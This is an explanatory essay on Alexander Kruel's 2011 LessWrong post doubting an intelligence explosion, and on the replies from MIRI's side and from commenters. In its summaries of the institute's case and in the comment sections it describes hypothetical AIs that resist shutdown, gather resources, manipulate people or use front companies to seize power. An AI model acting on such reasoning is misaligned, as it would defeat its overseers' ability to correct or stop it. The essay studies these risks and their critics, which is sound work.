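# Alexander Kruel's 2011 LessWrong post "Why I am skeptical of risks from AI"

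## The post and the claim it answered

Alexander Kruel posted the essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* in November 2011 under the name XiXiDu on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, decision-making and the future of artificial intelligence. He was answering the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small research charity that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute warned that an AI able to redesign itself could become powerful enough to destroy humanity, perhaps too fast for anyone to intervene, and it asked for donations to work on the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, had also started LessWrong, so Kruel was addressing the institute's home audience.

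Kruel wrote as an interested outsider. In the comments under the post, he granted that he had neither the background nor the patience to make the case precisely. In 2010 he had told another LessWrong member that he donated to the institute. From 2011 he also questioned experts in the field about AI, 37 of them according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Among those who gave full figures, the median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2035. Most respondents seem to have thought it implausible that this would lead to human extinction.

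The post condenses pieces that Kruel first wrote for his personal blog. It has ten short parts, each with a heading and a different reason for doubt, from the resources needed to improve a mind to the absence of visible alien civilizations.

The post has been retitled. An older address for the page contains the words "why i am skeptical of an intelligence explosion". An early commenter thought Kruel's complaint was about where this risk ranks among others, and proposed "Why an Intelligence Explosion is a Low-Priority Global Risk", a title that would not rule out donating to the institute. A later edit to the comment notes that the post's title had changed. Kruel adopted the suggestion but softened "is" to "might be". No text titled exactly "Why I am skeptical of risks from AI" has been found, so matching that title to this post is an inference, though a fairly safe one given the old address.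 *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, which Kruel posted in March 2012, has a similar title but is a separate piece, built around a list of premises that must all hold for the institute to deserve support.

The newer heading slightly understates the post's argument. Kruel also doubts that the case for an intelligence explosion justifies a probability "easily larger than 1%", which is a claim about its likelihood rather than its rank among other dangers.

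### The institute's case

The core idea is older than the institute. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the institute, summarized the modern version in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They argue that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100, and that if this happens, there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI will follow. They also argue that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, though a controlled one would do enormous good.

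The AI in question is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and perform most of the tasks that people can. Designing AI is one of those tasks, so an AGI as good at it as its own programmers could design a better version of itself. That version, being better at design, could do the same again. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and the rapid, large rise in machine intelligence that it would drive is called an intelligence explosion.

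Whether the loop explodes depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from each gain it makes. In a toy model, the first round of self-improvement adds one unit of intelligence, and each unit gained makes possible a further gain of $k$ units. The total gain is then $1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots$. If $k$ is below 1, the sum levels off at $1/(1-k)$, so with $k = 0.5$ the total is only twice the first gain. If $k$ stays at 1.1, the gain fifty rounds after the first is about 117 times as large as the first. Nobody had measured $k$ in 2011, and there is no reason to expect it to stay constant.

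The length of each round also matters. A runaway process with rounds of ten years would give people plenty of time to react. The institute worried most about a hard takeoff, an intelligence explosion that takes hours to weeks. The speed of software and the ease of copying it are part of the argument for one. Muehlhauser and Salamon point out that human biology limits nerve signals to 75 meters per second or less, whereas software can move to faster hardware. Raising and training a new human expert takes decades, but a program can be copied as soon as another computer is available, and the copy has everything the original learned. Programmers, or the AI itself, can also edit software far more freely than anyone can edit a brain. Copies that share a goal can also work together without the bargaining and rivalry that slow down groups of people.

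*Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a LessWrong page of 22 November 2011 that collects objections to the idea and defends it against them, relies heavily on the same points. The physicist David Deutsch had asked why AI should be any different when the world already has billions of human minds. The page answers that speed, copying and shared goals would be transformative even without any deeper advantage. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor and brain theorist, had objected that intelligence comes largely from training, which takes time. The page replies that an AI spread across the internet could learn from billions of sub-agents at once and pass each lesson to all the others almost instantly. Hawkins had also argued that physics limits any computer. The page accepts this but places the limits far beyond the intelligence needed to transform the solar system.

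These replies vary in quality. The one about copying rests on plain facts about software. The one about sub-agents assumes the AI already controls a large share of the world's computers, and Kruel wanted someone to explain, among other things, how it would get them.

The argument so far concerns only power, and the danger comes from a separate premise about goals. The institute thought that intelligence and goals are independent, so that a very capable system could pursue almost any aim, and that very few possible aims leave room for human beings. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its goal sets no limit. It bears people no ill will, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else," as Yudkowsky put it in a line that the LessWrong page repeats.

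Muehlhauser and Salamon also argue that an AI could be dangerous even if its goals look harmless. An AI is more likely to achieve almost any final goal if it survives, keeps that goal, and has more resources. It would therefore tend to resist shutdown and compete with people for matter and energy, whether its goal was to count grains of sand or prove theorems. The institute used the name "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity, and "unfriendly AI" for one whose goals are not. It held that Friendliness would be hard to achieve, since human values are complicated and a design that gets most of them right may still go badly wrong. It also held that researchers had to solve the problem before anyone built a self-improving AGI, because a hard takeoff would leave no second try.

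Defenders of the argument admitted that the evidence was thin. The page of criticisms addresses the complaint that there was too much theory and not enough data. It calls some of the existing evidence "old and incomplete" and adds that even the work then in progress would not be enough. Kruel had been telling the institute something similar since the previous year.

### The 2010 exchange

In August 2010 Kruel published a LessWrong post titled *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, which had over 500 comments by the following January. He mainly asked how an ordinary reader could check the institute's reasoning. He wrote that he could follow many of the arguments but could not tell a consistent story from a true one, and that in German he would call the whole construction a castle in the air. He added that no third party had examined it and there was no peer review, "yet people are willing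 to donate considerable amounts of money". He also asked why Vernor Vinge, Robin Hanson and Ray Kurzweil, who had all written about superhuman AI, were not doing everything in their power to warn the world, and why AI researchers like Marvin Minsky had not signaled their support.

Yudkowsky replied point by point but hastily, because he was preparing for the institute's annual conference, and he left other readers to find the links. On charity, he argued that a donor should discount each cause by the chance that its claims are false, then give everything to the one that does the most good per extra dollar, so being unsure was no reason to split donations. On the central question, he advised Kruel to picture one future where people build AIs that never take off and another where the AIs do, and to ask which makes more sense. Suspending judgment, he wrote, "is not a realistic policy". But his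 main answer was a reading list, with his own debate with Hanson near the top, and he told Kruel, "It sounds like you haven't done enough reading in key places". On peer review, he said scientists would gain no prestige from working through very long arguments by people they had never heard of. That may well explain why no review existed, but it didn't help a reader who needed one.

Kruel was not satisfied and wanted to see the formulas, variables and data behind the institute's probabilities in one place. He objected that pointing to thousands of posts and comments was not transparency. He also said he could not see how an AI confined to a computer would threaten anyone without advanced nanotechnology, an objection he repeated in the 2011 post.

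Another participant in the thread restated the complaint about castles in the air in terms of probability. If the institute's conclusion rests on a long chain of steps, its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. That product shrinks quickly. Ten steps at 90% each leave about 35%. A claim that needs all its premises to be true is called conjunctive. Yudkowsky thought his claim was disjunctive, meaning that several routes led to the same conclusion and only one had to work. In his first reply he had called the takeoff of AI the conclusion of many "disjunctive lines of reasoning". He now added that the key predictions were "antipredictions", statements that sound bold only because the listener starts from an unjustifiably narrow expectation. For example, he argued that most possible artificial minds would not happen to run at human speed,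 and most would not happen to be Friendly. He said the long arguments were there to counter people's habit of imagining machines as a kind of person.

This is a good answer on speed, where there really is no reason for a machine to match the human pace. It is weaker on goals, because programmers do not pick minds at random from all the possible ones. And Yudkowsky made an exception himself: the only argument that came near to being complicated, he said, was the one about recursive self-improvement. Kruel put much of his effort there in 2011. On 14 November of that year he also gave the dispute over the shape of the argument a post of its own, *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*

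When a reader raised technical objections to self-improvement under the 2011 post, Kruel explained why he had started arguing. He had long wondered why nobody had written down the case against an intelligence explosion, but a post's deletion prompted him to begin. It convinced him that more was going on "socially and psychologically" in the institute's project than in ordinary research.

### Dissent before 2011

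Kruel was not the first to dissent, though one commenter congratulated him on being, as far as the commenter could tell, "the first in our tribe to dissent". In May 2003, before LessWrong existed, Bill Hibbard criticized the institute's plans in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) for ignoring the role politics would have to play in making AI safe. Unlike Kruel, Hibbard shared the institute's worry about dangerous AI but disputed its remedy.

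The closest forerunner is Robin Hanson, an economist who shared a blog with Yudkowsky before LessWrong began. In late 2008 they argued there at length over whether a single AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, and they debated the question again in 2011. Hanson expected AI to transform the economy, but he thought its growth would involve the whole economy, with many projects trading and copying improvements, so that no single machine would get far ahead. In a later essay he compared minds to cities. Both have many parts that depend on one another, and nobody knows enough to redesign one all at once, so both improve best gradually. This argument about the returns to intelligence is better developed than most of what Kruel offered.

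Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer who had served as the Singularity Institute's director of research, published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* in October 2010. The scary idea was that building advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. Goertzel accepted that this was possible but denied that anyone at the institute had written out a solid argument that it was likely. He also objected to reasoning from the space of all possible minds to the few that human engineers would design and teach. He expected to learn more about safety by experimenting with early AGI systems than by theorizing in advance.

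LessWrong also had critics among its own members. In *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), one member continued a critical examination of the institute's most basic claims, but later wrote that the criticisms no longer applied after the institute became MIRI. Kruel did not claim to be first. In a comment under the page of criticisms, he listed two of his own posts, boasted that they were better than the objections the page had collected from famous technologists, and referred readers to Hanson, a LessWrong member called rwallace, and the researcher Katja Grace, all of whom had questioned whether AI could leap ahead so suddenly.

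## Kruel's arguments against a runaway AI

Kruel concedes more than his titles suggest. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, he agrees that evolution produced only some of the possible minds and that artificial designs may do things no product of natural selection could. He also agrees that an AGI won't care about people unless someone makes it care. His doubts are about the steps from a working AGI to a catastrophe. He often states these doubts as questions and leaves the reader to supply the premises.

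### Discovery and luck

The post opens with Donald Rumsfeld's 2002 remark about "unknown unknowns", the things people don't know that they don't know. Kruel uses the term for discoveries nobody knows to look for, and he thinks any dramatic improvement in intelligence depends on them. He compares intelligence to a searchlight for finding them. A brighter light reaches farther, but each discovery may also lie farther away than the last. An intelligence explosion would require the light's reach to grow faster than those distances, and Kruel writes, "I just don't see that to be a reasonable assumption."

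A small example, with numbers that are not Kruel's, shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each discovery doubles the speed of an AI's search, and that the first takes a year. If each discovery requires three times as much searching as the one before, the second takes 1.5 years and the third 2.25, so progress keeps slowing down even though the AI keeps getting smarter. If each requires only 1.5 times as much, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and the AI can make any number of discoveries within four years. The two cases differ only in how fast the required searching grows from one discovery to the next, which nobody knew.

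Kruel expects wide gaps because he thinks luck plays a large part in real novelty. He notes that intelligence, unlike evolution, has goals, plans ahead, experiments directly and borrows solutions from others. It can also jump from one working design to a better one when everything in between would fail. But he argues that these advantages help little with a discovery that nobody has any reason to look for, where both processes rely on "dumb luck". Even Einstein needed earlier discoveries to have made the time ripe. Kruel adds that the noisiness of the human brain may be useful, because it distracts people from the path that the evidence favors. The institute's supporters liked to say that nobody can know what a superhuman intelligence might come up with, and Kruel asks in response how the intelligence itself would know.

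Kruel developed his case in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, where he argues that a society makes unforeseeable discoveries because its members have many different aims and follow many routes that look unpromising. For example, Benoît Mandelbrot's research on fractals later gave film-makers a way to generate landscapes, which nobody could have foreseen when he began. An AI with one simple goal would lack that variety. Kruel also asks whether a chimpanzee's brain, sped up a million times, would quickly reach human intelligence. If not, he sees no reason to assume that a human-level mind could become far more intelligent through speed alone.

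The post uses two examples from nature to argue that intelligence has a modest lead over evolution. One is altruism, which Kruel describes as working "two levels above the individual and one level above society". He seems to mean that its benefits appear at a scale no individual can see, and that humans have designed nothing as ingenious. The other is flight. Engineers had birds and insects to study, yet aircraft are still far less energy-efficient and maneuverable. Kruel admits that a Boeing 747 freighter carries more relative to its weight than a harpy eagle, which can lift over three-quarters of its own weight, but the eagle can take its load from a mountainside. He concludes that people never reached flight "strongly above" the natural level, so a working example of general intelligence may not lead quickly to something better at everything.

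Kruel doubts that an intelligence explosion is comfortably more than 1% likely because he thinks intelligence has too small an advantage over evolution to justify a higher estimate. He doesn't derive the 1% figure. He says a definite answer would require knowing how much a large jump in intelligence depends on chance discovery and how much on engineering within known ideas.

### The cost of getting smarter

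Kruel argues that even if an AI can improve itself, doing so may not be worthwhile. He suspects that each gain in intelligence makes the next one take more computation and time. A rational agent values intelligence only as a means to its goal. If an upgrade would use more resources than its benefit to that goal justifies, the agent does better to pursue the goal with the intelligence it has, or to put its resources into something else, such as better sensors.

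The trade-off is easy to write down, though Kruel does not do so. Let an upgrade take $C$ hours and raise the AI's working speed by a fraction $g$, and let $T$ be the hours it has left for its task. The upgrade pays only if

$$(T - C)(1 + g) > T, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad T > \frac{C(1+g)}{g}.$$

An upgrade that takes 600 hours and adds 20% is worthwhile only if the AI has more than 3,600 hours left. If the next one takes twice as long and adds half as much, the threshold rises to 13,200 hours. An AI with a deadline would stop improving itself at some point, and if the time needed for each gain rises steeply, it would stop well before any intelligence explosion. An AI with no deadline has much less reason to stop, so the argument is stronger for tasks that end.

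Kruel also asks whether a mind can handle its own complexity, when many people can't even handle the complexity of a worm's brain. In the 2012 post he quotes the AI researcher Shane Legg, who thought that even theoretically optimal algorithms might get "strongly diminishing intelligence returns" from extra computing power. An AI also has a reason not to build a successor if it can't prove that the successor will keep the same goals.

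Kruel compares a runaway AI to antimatter to argue that something can be possible in principle but too impractical to matter. Half a gram of antimatter would match the Hiroshima bomb, and nothing in physics forbids making it, but he cites a figure of 2 billion years to produce that much.

### Learning at the world's pace

Kruel next argues that a mind acquires most of its abilities by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, rather than by thinking, so how fast it learns depends on how fast the world responds. He imagines a computer emulation of an adult human mind that wants to become a pick-up artist, someone who practices techniques for seducing strangers. With only an internet connection, it would need some kind of avatar, and then it would have to wait for people to react. An emulated toddler would find this harder still, and an AGI might lack even the abilities that a toddler is born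 with. This matters because in the scenarios Kruel was answering, the AI often talks people into helping it. If learning to persuade takes 40 hours of thinking and 60 hours of waiting for replies (again, not Kruel's numbers), a mind that thinks a million times faster still needs about 60 hours.

People often cited AIXI as proof that a simple algorithm could, in principle, reach superhuman intelligence without such help. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents AIXI, a theoretical agent, as a mathematical definition of the problem AI researchers are trying to solve. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. To choose the next action, it considers every computer program that could have produced its experience so far and treats each one as a guess about how the world works. A program $\ell$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$,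 so a guess that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI then takes the action with the highest total expected reward, averaged over all the guesses according to their weights.

No computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an answer. Hutter calls this the model's major drawback and offers a restricted version, which considers only programs up to $l$ bits long and runs each for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Its computing time is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen letters of text, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$.

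Kruel grants that AIXI "proves that there is a general theory of intelligence". But he thinks it is as far from a real human-level AI as a Turing machine (an imaginary computer with endless memory) is from a supercomputer with the capacity of a human brain. Later work supports him on the mathematics. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that even a program that runs forever and keeps revising its answer cannot compute the standard form of AIXI, though it can approximate a version that chooses nearly the best action. They write that AIXI "can only serve as an ideal", but one that had inspired some impressive applications. The best known of these predates Kruel's post. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first approximation that a real computer could run, and reported encouraging results in a variety of test environments.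 Goertzel, whom Kruel quotes in 2012, thought that attempts to scale the theory down had so far worked only for "very simple toy problems".

Kruel then asks why, if learning algorithms are so powerful, nobody has seen one teach itself chess "starting with nothing but the rules". Chess should be an easy case for his opponents, because its rules fit on a page and a program can play itself as fast as the hardware allows, without waiting for events in the physical world. This is one of the few places in the post where Kruel names a concrete result that would count against him.

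### Getting hold of resources

Suppose an AI could improve itself but needed more hardware to do so. The institute's scenarios often gave such an AI advanced nanotechnology, machines that assemble materials molecule by molecule and could build almost anything overnight. Kruel calls the absence of these machines "an immense blow" to the idea of a runaway AI. Without them, an AI would have to work through the human economy, for example by buying shares in chip manufacturers and getting them to make more or better processors. It would need people for most of the work and would have to manipulate them without its creators noticing.

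Acquiring resources takes great ability, and Kruel considers it circular to say that self-improvement would supply that ability, since self-improvement needs the resources first. The AI would therefore have to acquire them with the intelligence it started with, slowly and in view of other people. Kruel argues that it could not simply design nanotechnology and trick someone into building it, because a high-end factory depends on many suppliers and people "will ask questions". He responds "But what, magic?" to the suggestion that the AI would find some route nobody has thought of.

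*Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* illustrates the point with the example of 100 leading scientists and military strategists sent back to ancient Rome with machine guns. They know vastly more than the Romans, but they run out of ammunition and can't make more without an industrial society. The guns represent the supercomputer that the AI starts with, and Rome represents the present world.

Kruel also argues that an AI could not easily hide its plans. To keep its goals intact through a redesign, it must understand its own workings and predict what the new version will do. If it has methods for that, he asks why its creators couldn't use them to predict the AI. If nobody can make such predictions, the AI can't safely improve itself. The argument assumes that the creators can understand the AI's workings about as well as the AI can, and that they try to.

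### A gradual arrival

Kruel sees no evidence for a single principle that, once discovered, would let people "grow superhuman intelligence overnight". He thinks intelligence may be modular, a collection of separate abilities, or too messy for any one algorithm to capture. In that case, people would reach AGI by slowly improving expert systems, programs that each do one narrow job well.

Kruel expects specialized programs to be hard to combine into a general mind. A program that does only one thing can be optimized for it, whereas a general mind has to stay flexible and is therefore less efficient at each task. Combining a superb chess program with a superb translation program therefore doesn't produce an agent that is superb at both and can use both skills in its plans. If AGI develops slowly in this way, people may be able to learn from small mistakes, and the institute's claim that there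 will be no second try loses its main support. In 2012 Kruel added that slow development might also leave enough time to work out Friendly AI.

### Goals with limits

Besides doubting the AI's power, Kruel doubts that a powerful AI would use it to take over the world. The institute argues that an AI would be indifferent to people. Kruel replies that it would also be indifferent to seizing the universe unless its makers gave it that aim. If they ask for as many digits of pi as possible, the request doesn't specify how fast to work or how much matter to use. He thinks most AIs with simple goals would "just bob up and down as slowly as possible".

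Kruel argues that a paperclip maximizer would need strange designers, skilled enough to build a machine that can take over the universe, yet who forget to set limits of time, space and energy on its task. He expects any advanced AI to come with many such limits. He concludes that the harmless outcomes may far outnumber those where the AI works perfectly except that it never stops.

In 2012 Kruel extended the argument to self-protection. Muehlhauser and Salamon had held that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to survive and gather resources. Kruel answered that an AI could make paperclips until someone turned it off and be indifferent to being turned off. He also imagined Apple building a machine to answer questions. If asked for 1 + 1, the machine could in theory use up the universe checking the foundations of arithmetic for contradictions, but no company would want such a product. A sensible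 design would give good answers in reasonable time and leave capacity for the next customer.

### The empty sky

Kruel's last argument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe is vast and old yet shows no sign of other civilizations. He assumes that life on Earth is nothing special, so other technological civilizations have probably existed, and that even one of them could have left visible traces. If civilizations often ended by building paperclip maximizers, those machines would spread outward and consume whatever they reached. Astronomers might then see the effects, but they have seen no sign of them.

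The argument applies to runaway AI more than to most other disasters. A civilization that destroys itself through nuclear war or an engineered disease leaves a quiet planet, so an empty sky is compatible with either. Kruel infers that unfriendly AI is probably not the worst existential risk (a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future). He also considers this the only empirical test available to anyone who isn't building an AGI.

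### From doubt to low priority

None of these arguments proves that an intelligence explosion can't happen, and a small chance of extinction might still be worth spending a lot of money to reduce. To show that AI risk is a low priority, Kruel needed to explain how his doubts combine and what a donor should do given the combined result.

He began with the institute's claim that many separate routes lead to an intelligence explosion. In his companion post, *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, he responds with the example of Mary, who may buy something at a supermarket. She will go if she is hungry, is thirsty or needs a coffee machine, so the prediction looks safe. But she also needs money, and the supermarket must be open. Kruel adds that he doesn't even know whether Mary is a human or a dog. Having several routes makes a prediction more likely only if the conditions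 they all share are met. For AI, he says, those conditions are implicit in the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "explosive recursive self-improvement". If there is a 10% chance that the shared conditions are met, and a 99% chance that some route works once they are, the overall chance is only 9.9%.

*Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* sets out five premises for what LessWrong members called "FOOM", a hard takeoff:

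1. Fast, dangerous self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is the default result of creating an AGI.
5. People will develop AGI quickly.

Kruel writes the probability of FOOM as the probability that all five premises are true, $P(P_1 \wedge P_2 \wedge P_3 \wedge P_4 \wedge P_5)$, but doesn't assign any numbers. For example, if the premises were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the probability of FOOM would be $0.7^5$, or about 17%. To reach the 1% that Kruel mentions in 2011, each premise would need a probability of about 40%.

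The premises are not independent, however. Anything economically feasible is also physically and logically possible, so the third of Kruel's five premises implies the first two, and only three need separate estimates. If the third has a 70% chance of being true, and each of the last two has a 70% chance given the premises before it, the chance that all five are true is $0.7^3$, or about 34%. Kruel says, though, that a full list of premises would be longer.

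Four more premises concern the charity. The institute must be able to solve Friendly AI, and its work must not make dangerous AI more likely, as it could if someone stole its findings. Its work must also not lead to something worse than extinction, which Kruel thinks a half-successful Friendly AI might do. Finally, now must be a sensible time to donate. On this last premise, Kruel quotes Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities, who suspected that by the time such research became useful, there would be better tools for doing it, perhaps narrow AI.

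The premise about solving the problem is important to the argument because it can make AI a poor cause even for someone who finds the danger likely. Kruel supposes that unfriendly AI has a 60% chance of wiping out humanity and some other danger a 10% chance. If the chance of solving Friendly AI is less than a sixth of the chance of solving the other problem, a donor does more good by supporting work on the other. The companion post gives a more extreme example, in which one danger has a probability of 0.7 and a 0.0001 chance of being solved, and another has a probability of 0.1 and a 0.1 chance of being solved. The products are 0.00007 and 0.01, so effort on the less likely danger does about 140 times as much good.

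Kruel also distrusts probabilities that rest only on argument. He asks readers to imagine that the only case for climate change came from essays by someone who had never studied the climate. He would not tell everyone to stop emitting carbon dioxide because of those essays, nor would he pay for a billion-dollar asteroid defense because someone had reasoned that big rocks might be out there. If nobody had studied the safety of particle accelerators, a persuasive blog post might lead him to estimate a 20% chance that one would destroy the universe, which would be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He concludes that arguments alone justify "further attention and research, but not much more".

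Kruel knows that this conflicts with the usual rule for decisions, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. If the stakes are large enough, the rule favors even a very unlikely payoff. LessWrong users call the extreme case Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. Kruel admits that he can't show what is wrong with the reasoning and rejects it on "a strong gut feeling". He quotes the mathematician John Baez in support, who argued that averages are a good guide for small, repeatable bets, but that caution may be wiser when the stakes are high and there is only one try.

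Before anything else, Kruel wanted more research on how to decide under such uncertainty. In a comment under the 2012 post, he wrote that he would never have criticized the institute if it had said only that AI might pose a risk and that people should evaluate it carefully.

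## How readers answered

The comments under *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* are several times as long as the post. Readers defend the institute in many of them. But two readers, JoshuaZ in that thread and antigonus under a later page, gave Kruel better arguments than some of his own.

### Discovery, flight and evolution

Kruel had attributed great discoveries to luck. One commenter replied that innovation increases with the number of scientists, their ability, their time for research, and how closely they are in contact. Luck could explain why numbers and time matter, since more attempts lead to more discoveries, but not why ability and contact do. The commenter added that AGIs no smarter than people could greatly increase all four.

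In reply to a similar argument, JoshuaZ said that adding more scientists brings diminishing returns. Some major universities have more scientists today than at any time in the nineteenth century, yet ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations don't keep appearing. So although the appeal to innovation refutes "dumb luck" as a general explanation of discovery, it doesn't settle whether each discovery is harder to make than the last.

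Kruel had also suggested that the brain's noisiness helps people stumble on new ideas. A reader asked why a superintelligent AI couldn't consider and test that possibility. The objection seems decisive, because if noise helps, a programmer can add random choices to a search.

Kruel's comparison with birds held up worst. An animal's strength depends roughly on the cross-section of its muscles and bones, which grows with the square of its length, while its weight grows with the cube. An ant made ten times longer, wider and taller would be about a hundred times as strong but a thousand times as heavy, so it could lift only a tenth as much relative to its weight. A huge aircraft should therefore do far worse than an eagle on Kruel's measure, but the 747 does better. Another reader pointed out that cars, trains and boats carry people faster than any animal and for longer. Kruel's remark about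 maneuverability still holds, though nobody explained why maneuverability should be the test.

JoshuaZ instead noted that only a few tens of species have developed much intelligence, which suggests that it takes a lot of resources and rarely brings enough benefit to justify them. Logos01 replied that evolution selects for whatever spreads genes, not for intelligence as such. Engineers can aim at intelligence directly, just as they aimed at the atomic bomb and the Saturn V rocket, which have no evolutionary equivalent. JoshuaZ answered that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't aim at intelligence either, and would make itself only as intelligent as it needed to be to make paperclips. Logos01 is right about the years when people are building the AI and want it as capable as possible. Once the AI chooses its own upgrades, JoshuaZ's point applies, because the resources each upgrade takes matter again.

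### Credit, conversation and haste

Kruel thought it was circular to assume that an AI would get the resources it needed for self-improvement by improving itself. An AI could avoid this problem by borrowing. One commenter suggested that an AI with a convincing business plan and a front company could borrow heavily, then either repay its lenders after improving itself or seize power and not repay them. People do lend to companies that haven't yet made a profit. But borrowing wouldn't make the process fast, because the AI would still have to buy chips from existing factories. It would also have to fool its lenders before it had become any smarter.

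One reader found Kruel's early arguments weak and his later ones better. This reader thought an AI could learn to manipulate people through text alone. Messages need little memory or bandwidth, and an AI could talk to vast numbers of people at once. If learning the skill took 60 one-hour conversations, an AI that held them all at once would need one hour instead of 60, though it would save less time if each conversation had to build on the one before. The same reader doubted that talk alone would give an AI much of a way to cause human extinction.

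Another commenter noted that the approximation of AIXI built by Veness and colleagues could already teach itself Pac-Man, and proposed having two copies learn chess by playing each other. Someone searched for such an experiment and found nothing interesting.

Kruel had also expected most AIs with simple goals to pursue them slowly. A commenter replied that people don't build machines like that. Stock-trading programs and question-answering systems mostly work as fast as they can, because their owners want speed. This rebuts the idea that AIs would be slow, but not Kruel's point about limits, since a program that trades in milliseconds can still have a fixed budget.

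Kruel's argument relied on designers wanting to limit their AI, but the commenter Logos01 would deliberately leave limits out. When JoshuaZ wrote that nobody would make an AGI whose goal was to become as intelligent as possible, Logos01 answered, "I would." Logos01 also found it acceptable for a sufficiently "human" AI to convert the Earth's available carbon and silicon into computing material. One forum commenter's view is weak evidence of what a laboratory would do.

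### Danger without an explosion

Some readers argued that AI could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. One argued that an AGI with a good model of the world could be extremely destructive even if the returns to intelligence diminish, because it could spread across a huge number of existing computers. Another pointed out that an AI might stop improving and still be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees.

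Logos01 thought that even AGIs no smarter than a brilliant person would be frightening if there were 10,000 of them for every human. A skeptic in the thread said amoral, fast-thinking Isaac Newtons would not be a worry unless they made up at least 1% of the population. When TheOtherDave asked what important threshold lay between 700,000 Newtons and 70 million (about 1%), the skeptic lowered the figure to about 1,000, or any number that governments didn't know about.

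Under *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a member called faul_sname calculated the cost of running artificial minds. The lowest estimate faul_sname had seen for the brain's computing power was 38 million gigaflops (a gigaflop is a billion calculations per second). At $1.80 per gigaflop, hardware to match one brain would cost just under $70 million, and at 2 gigaflops per watt it would draw 19 megawatts. Trillions of artificial minds were therefore out of reach on 2011 hardware, though faul_sname later conceded that new kinds of transistor might solve the power problem.

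These replies refute the idea that AI is safe if it can't improve itself explosively, but they don't defend the institute's claim that there would be no second try, because that claim depends on the improvement being fast.

In the top-rated comment under the page of criticisms, LessWrong member Vladimir Nesov argued that what ultimately matters is working out what humane values are and putting them into effect. People could lose the ability to do that through a sudden intelligence explosion, or gradually, by altering their own minds until nobody held the old values. Nesov expected AGI to lead to an explosion, but he thought it wrong to make the importance or urgency of Friendly AI, the institute's project, depend on one.

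That makes the institute's research useful in more futures but weakens the case for putting AI first. If technologies that alter human minds are just as threatening, a donor needs a reason to think a charity working on machine goals can help with those too. A commenter called Giles partly answered this by saying that self-improving AI had a special place because it was also part of the institute's proposed solution.

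### The empty sky in numbers

One reader called Kruel's Fermi argument one of the best against paperclip maximizers and worried that the institute had not dealt with it properly. Others replied that the puzzle applies to any civilization that spreads through space, whether of machines or people. We may see none because intelligent life hardly ever arises. Robin Hanson calls whatever step makes such civilizations rare the Great Filter. If humanity has already passed it, an empty sky is little evidence about the dangers ahead.

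A commenter showed how little by starting with these probabilities:

| Possibility | Before looking | After seeing no one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intelligent life is common and visible | 20% | 0% |
| It is common but hidden | 5% | 6.25% |
| It often arises but destroys itself | 5% | 6.25% |
| It is rare | 70% | 87.5% |

The empty sky rules out the first possibility, leaving three that add up to 80%. Dividing each by 0.8 brings the total back to 100%. Self-destruction rises only from 5% to 6.25%, because most of the freed probability goes to the possibility that was already the most likely.

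The commenter didn't do this, but the same figures can be used for a rough test of Kruel's inference. Suppose runaway AIs would fill the sky if intelligent life were common and typically produced them. The chance of an empty sky is then 70% if runaway AI is typical and 80% if it isn't. Someone who started out thinking these equally likely should lower their probability that runaway AI is typical from 50% to about 47%. Kruel's argument therefore counts only slightly against runaway AI, unless there is good reason to think intelligent life is common.

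The result changes under the self-indication assumption, a controversial rule that favors hypotheses under which more observers like oneself exist. The commenter calculated that this would practically eliminate the possibility that intelligence is rare, leaving hidden civilizations and self-destruction with a 50% probability each. But the rule would also lead people to conclude that they were living in a simulation, so it is an unreliable basis for conclusions about real stars.

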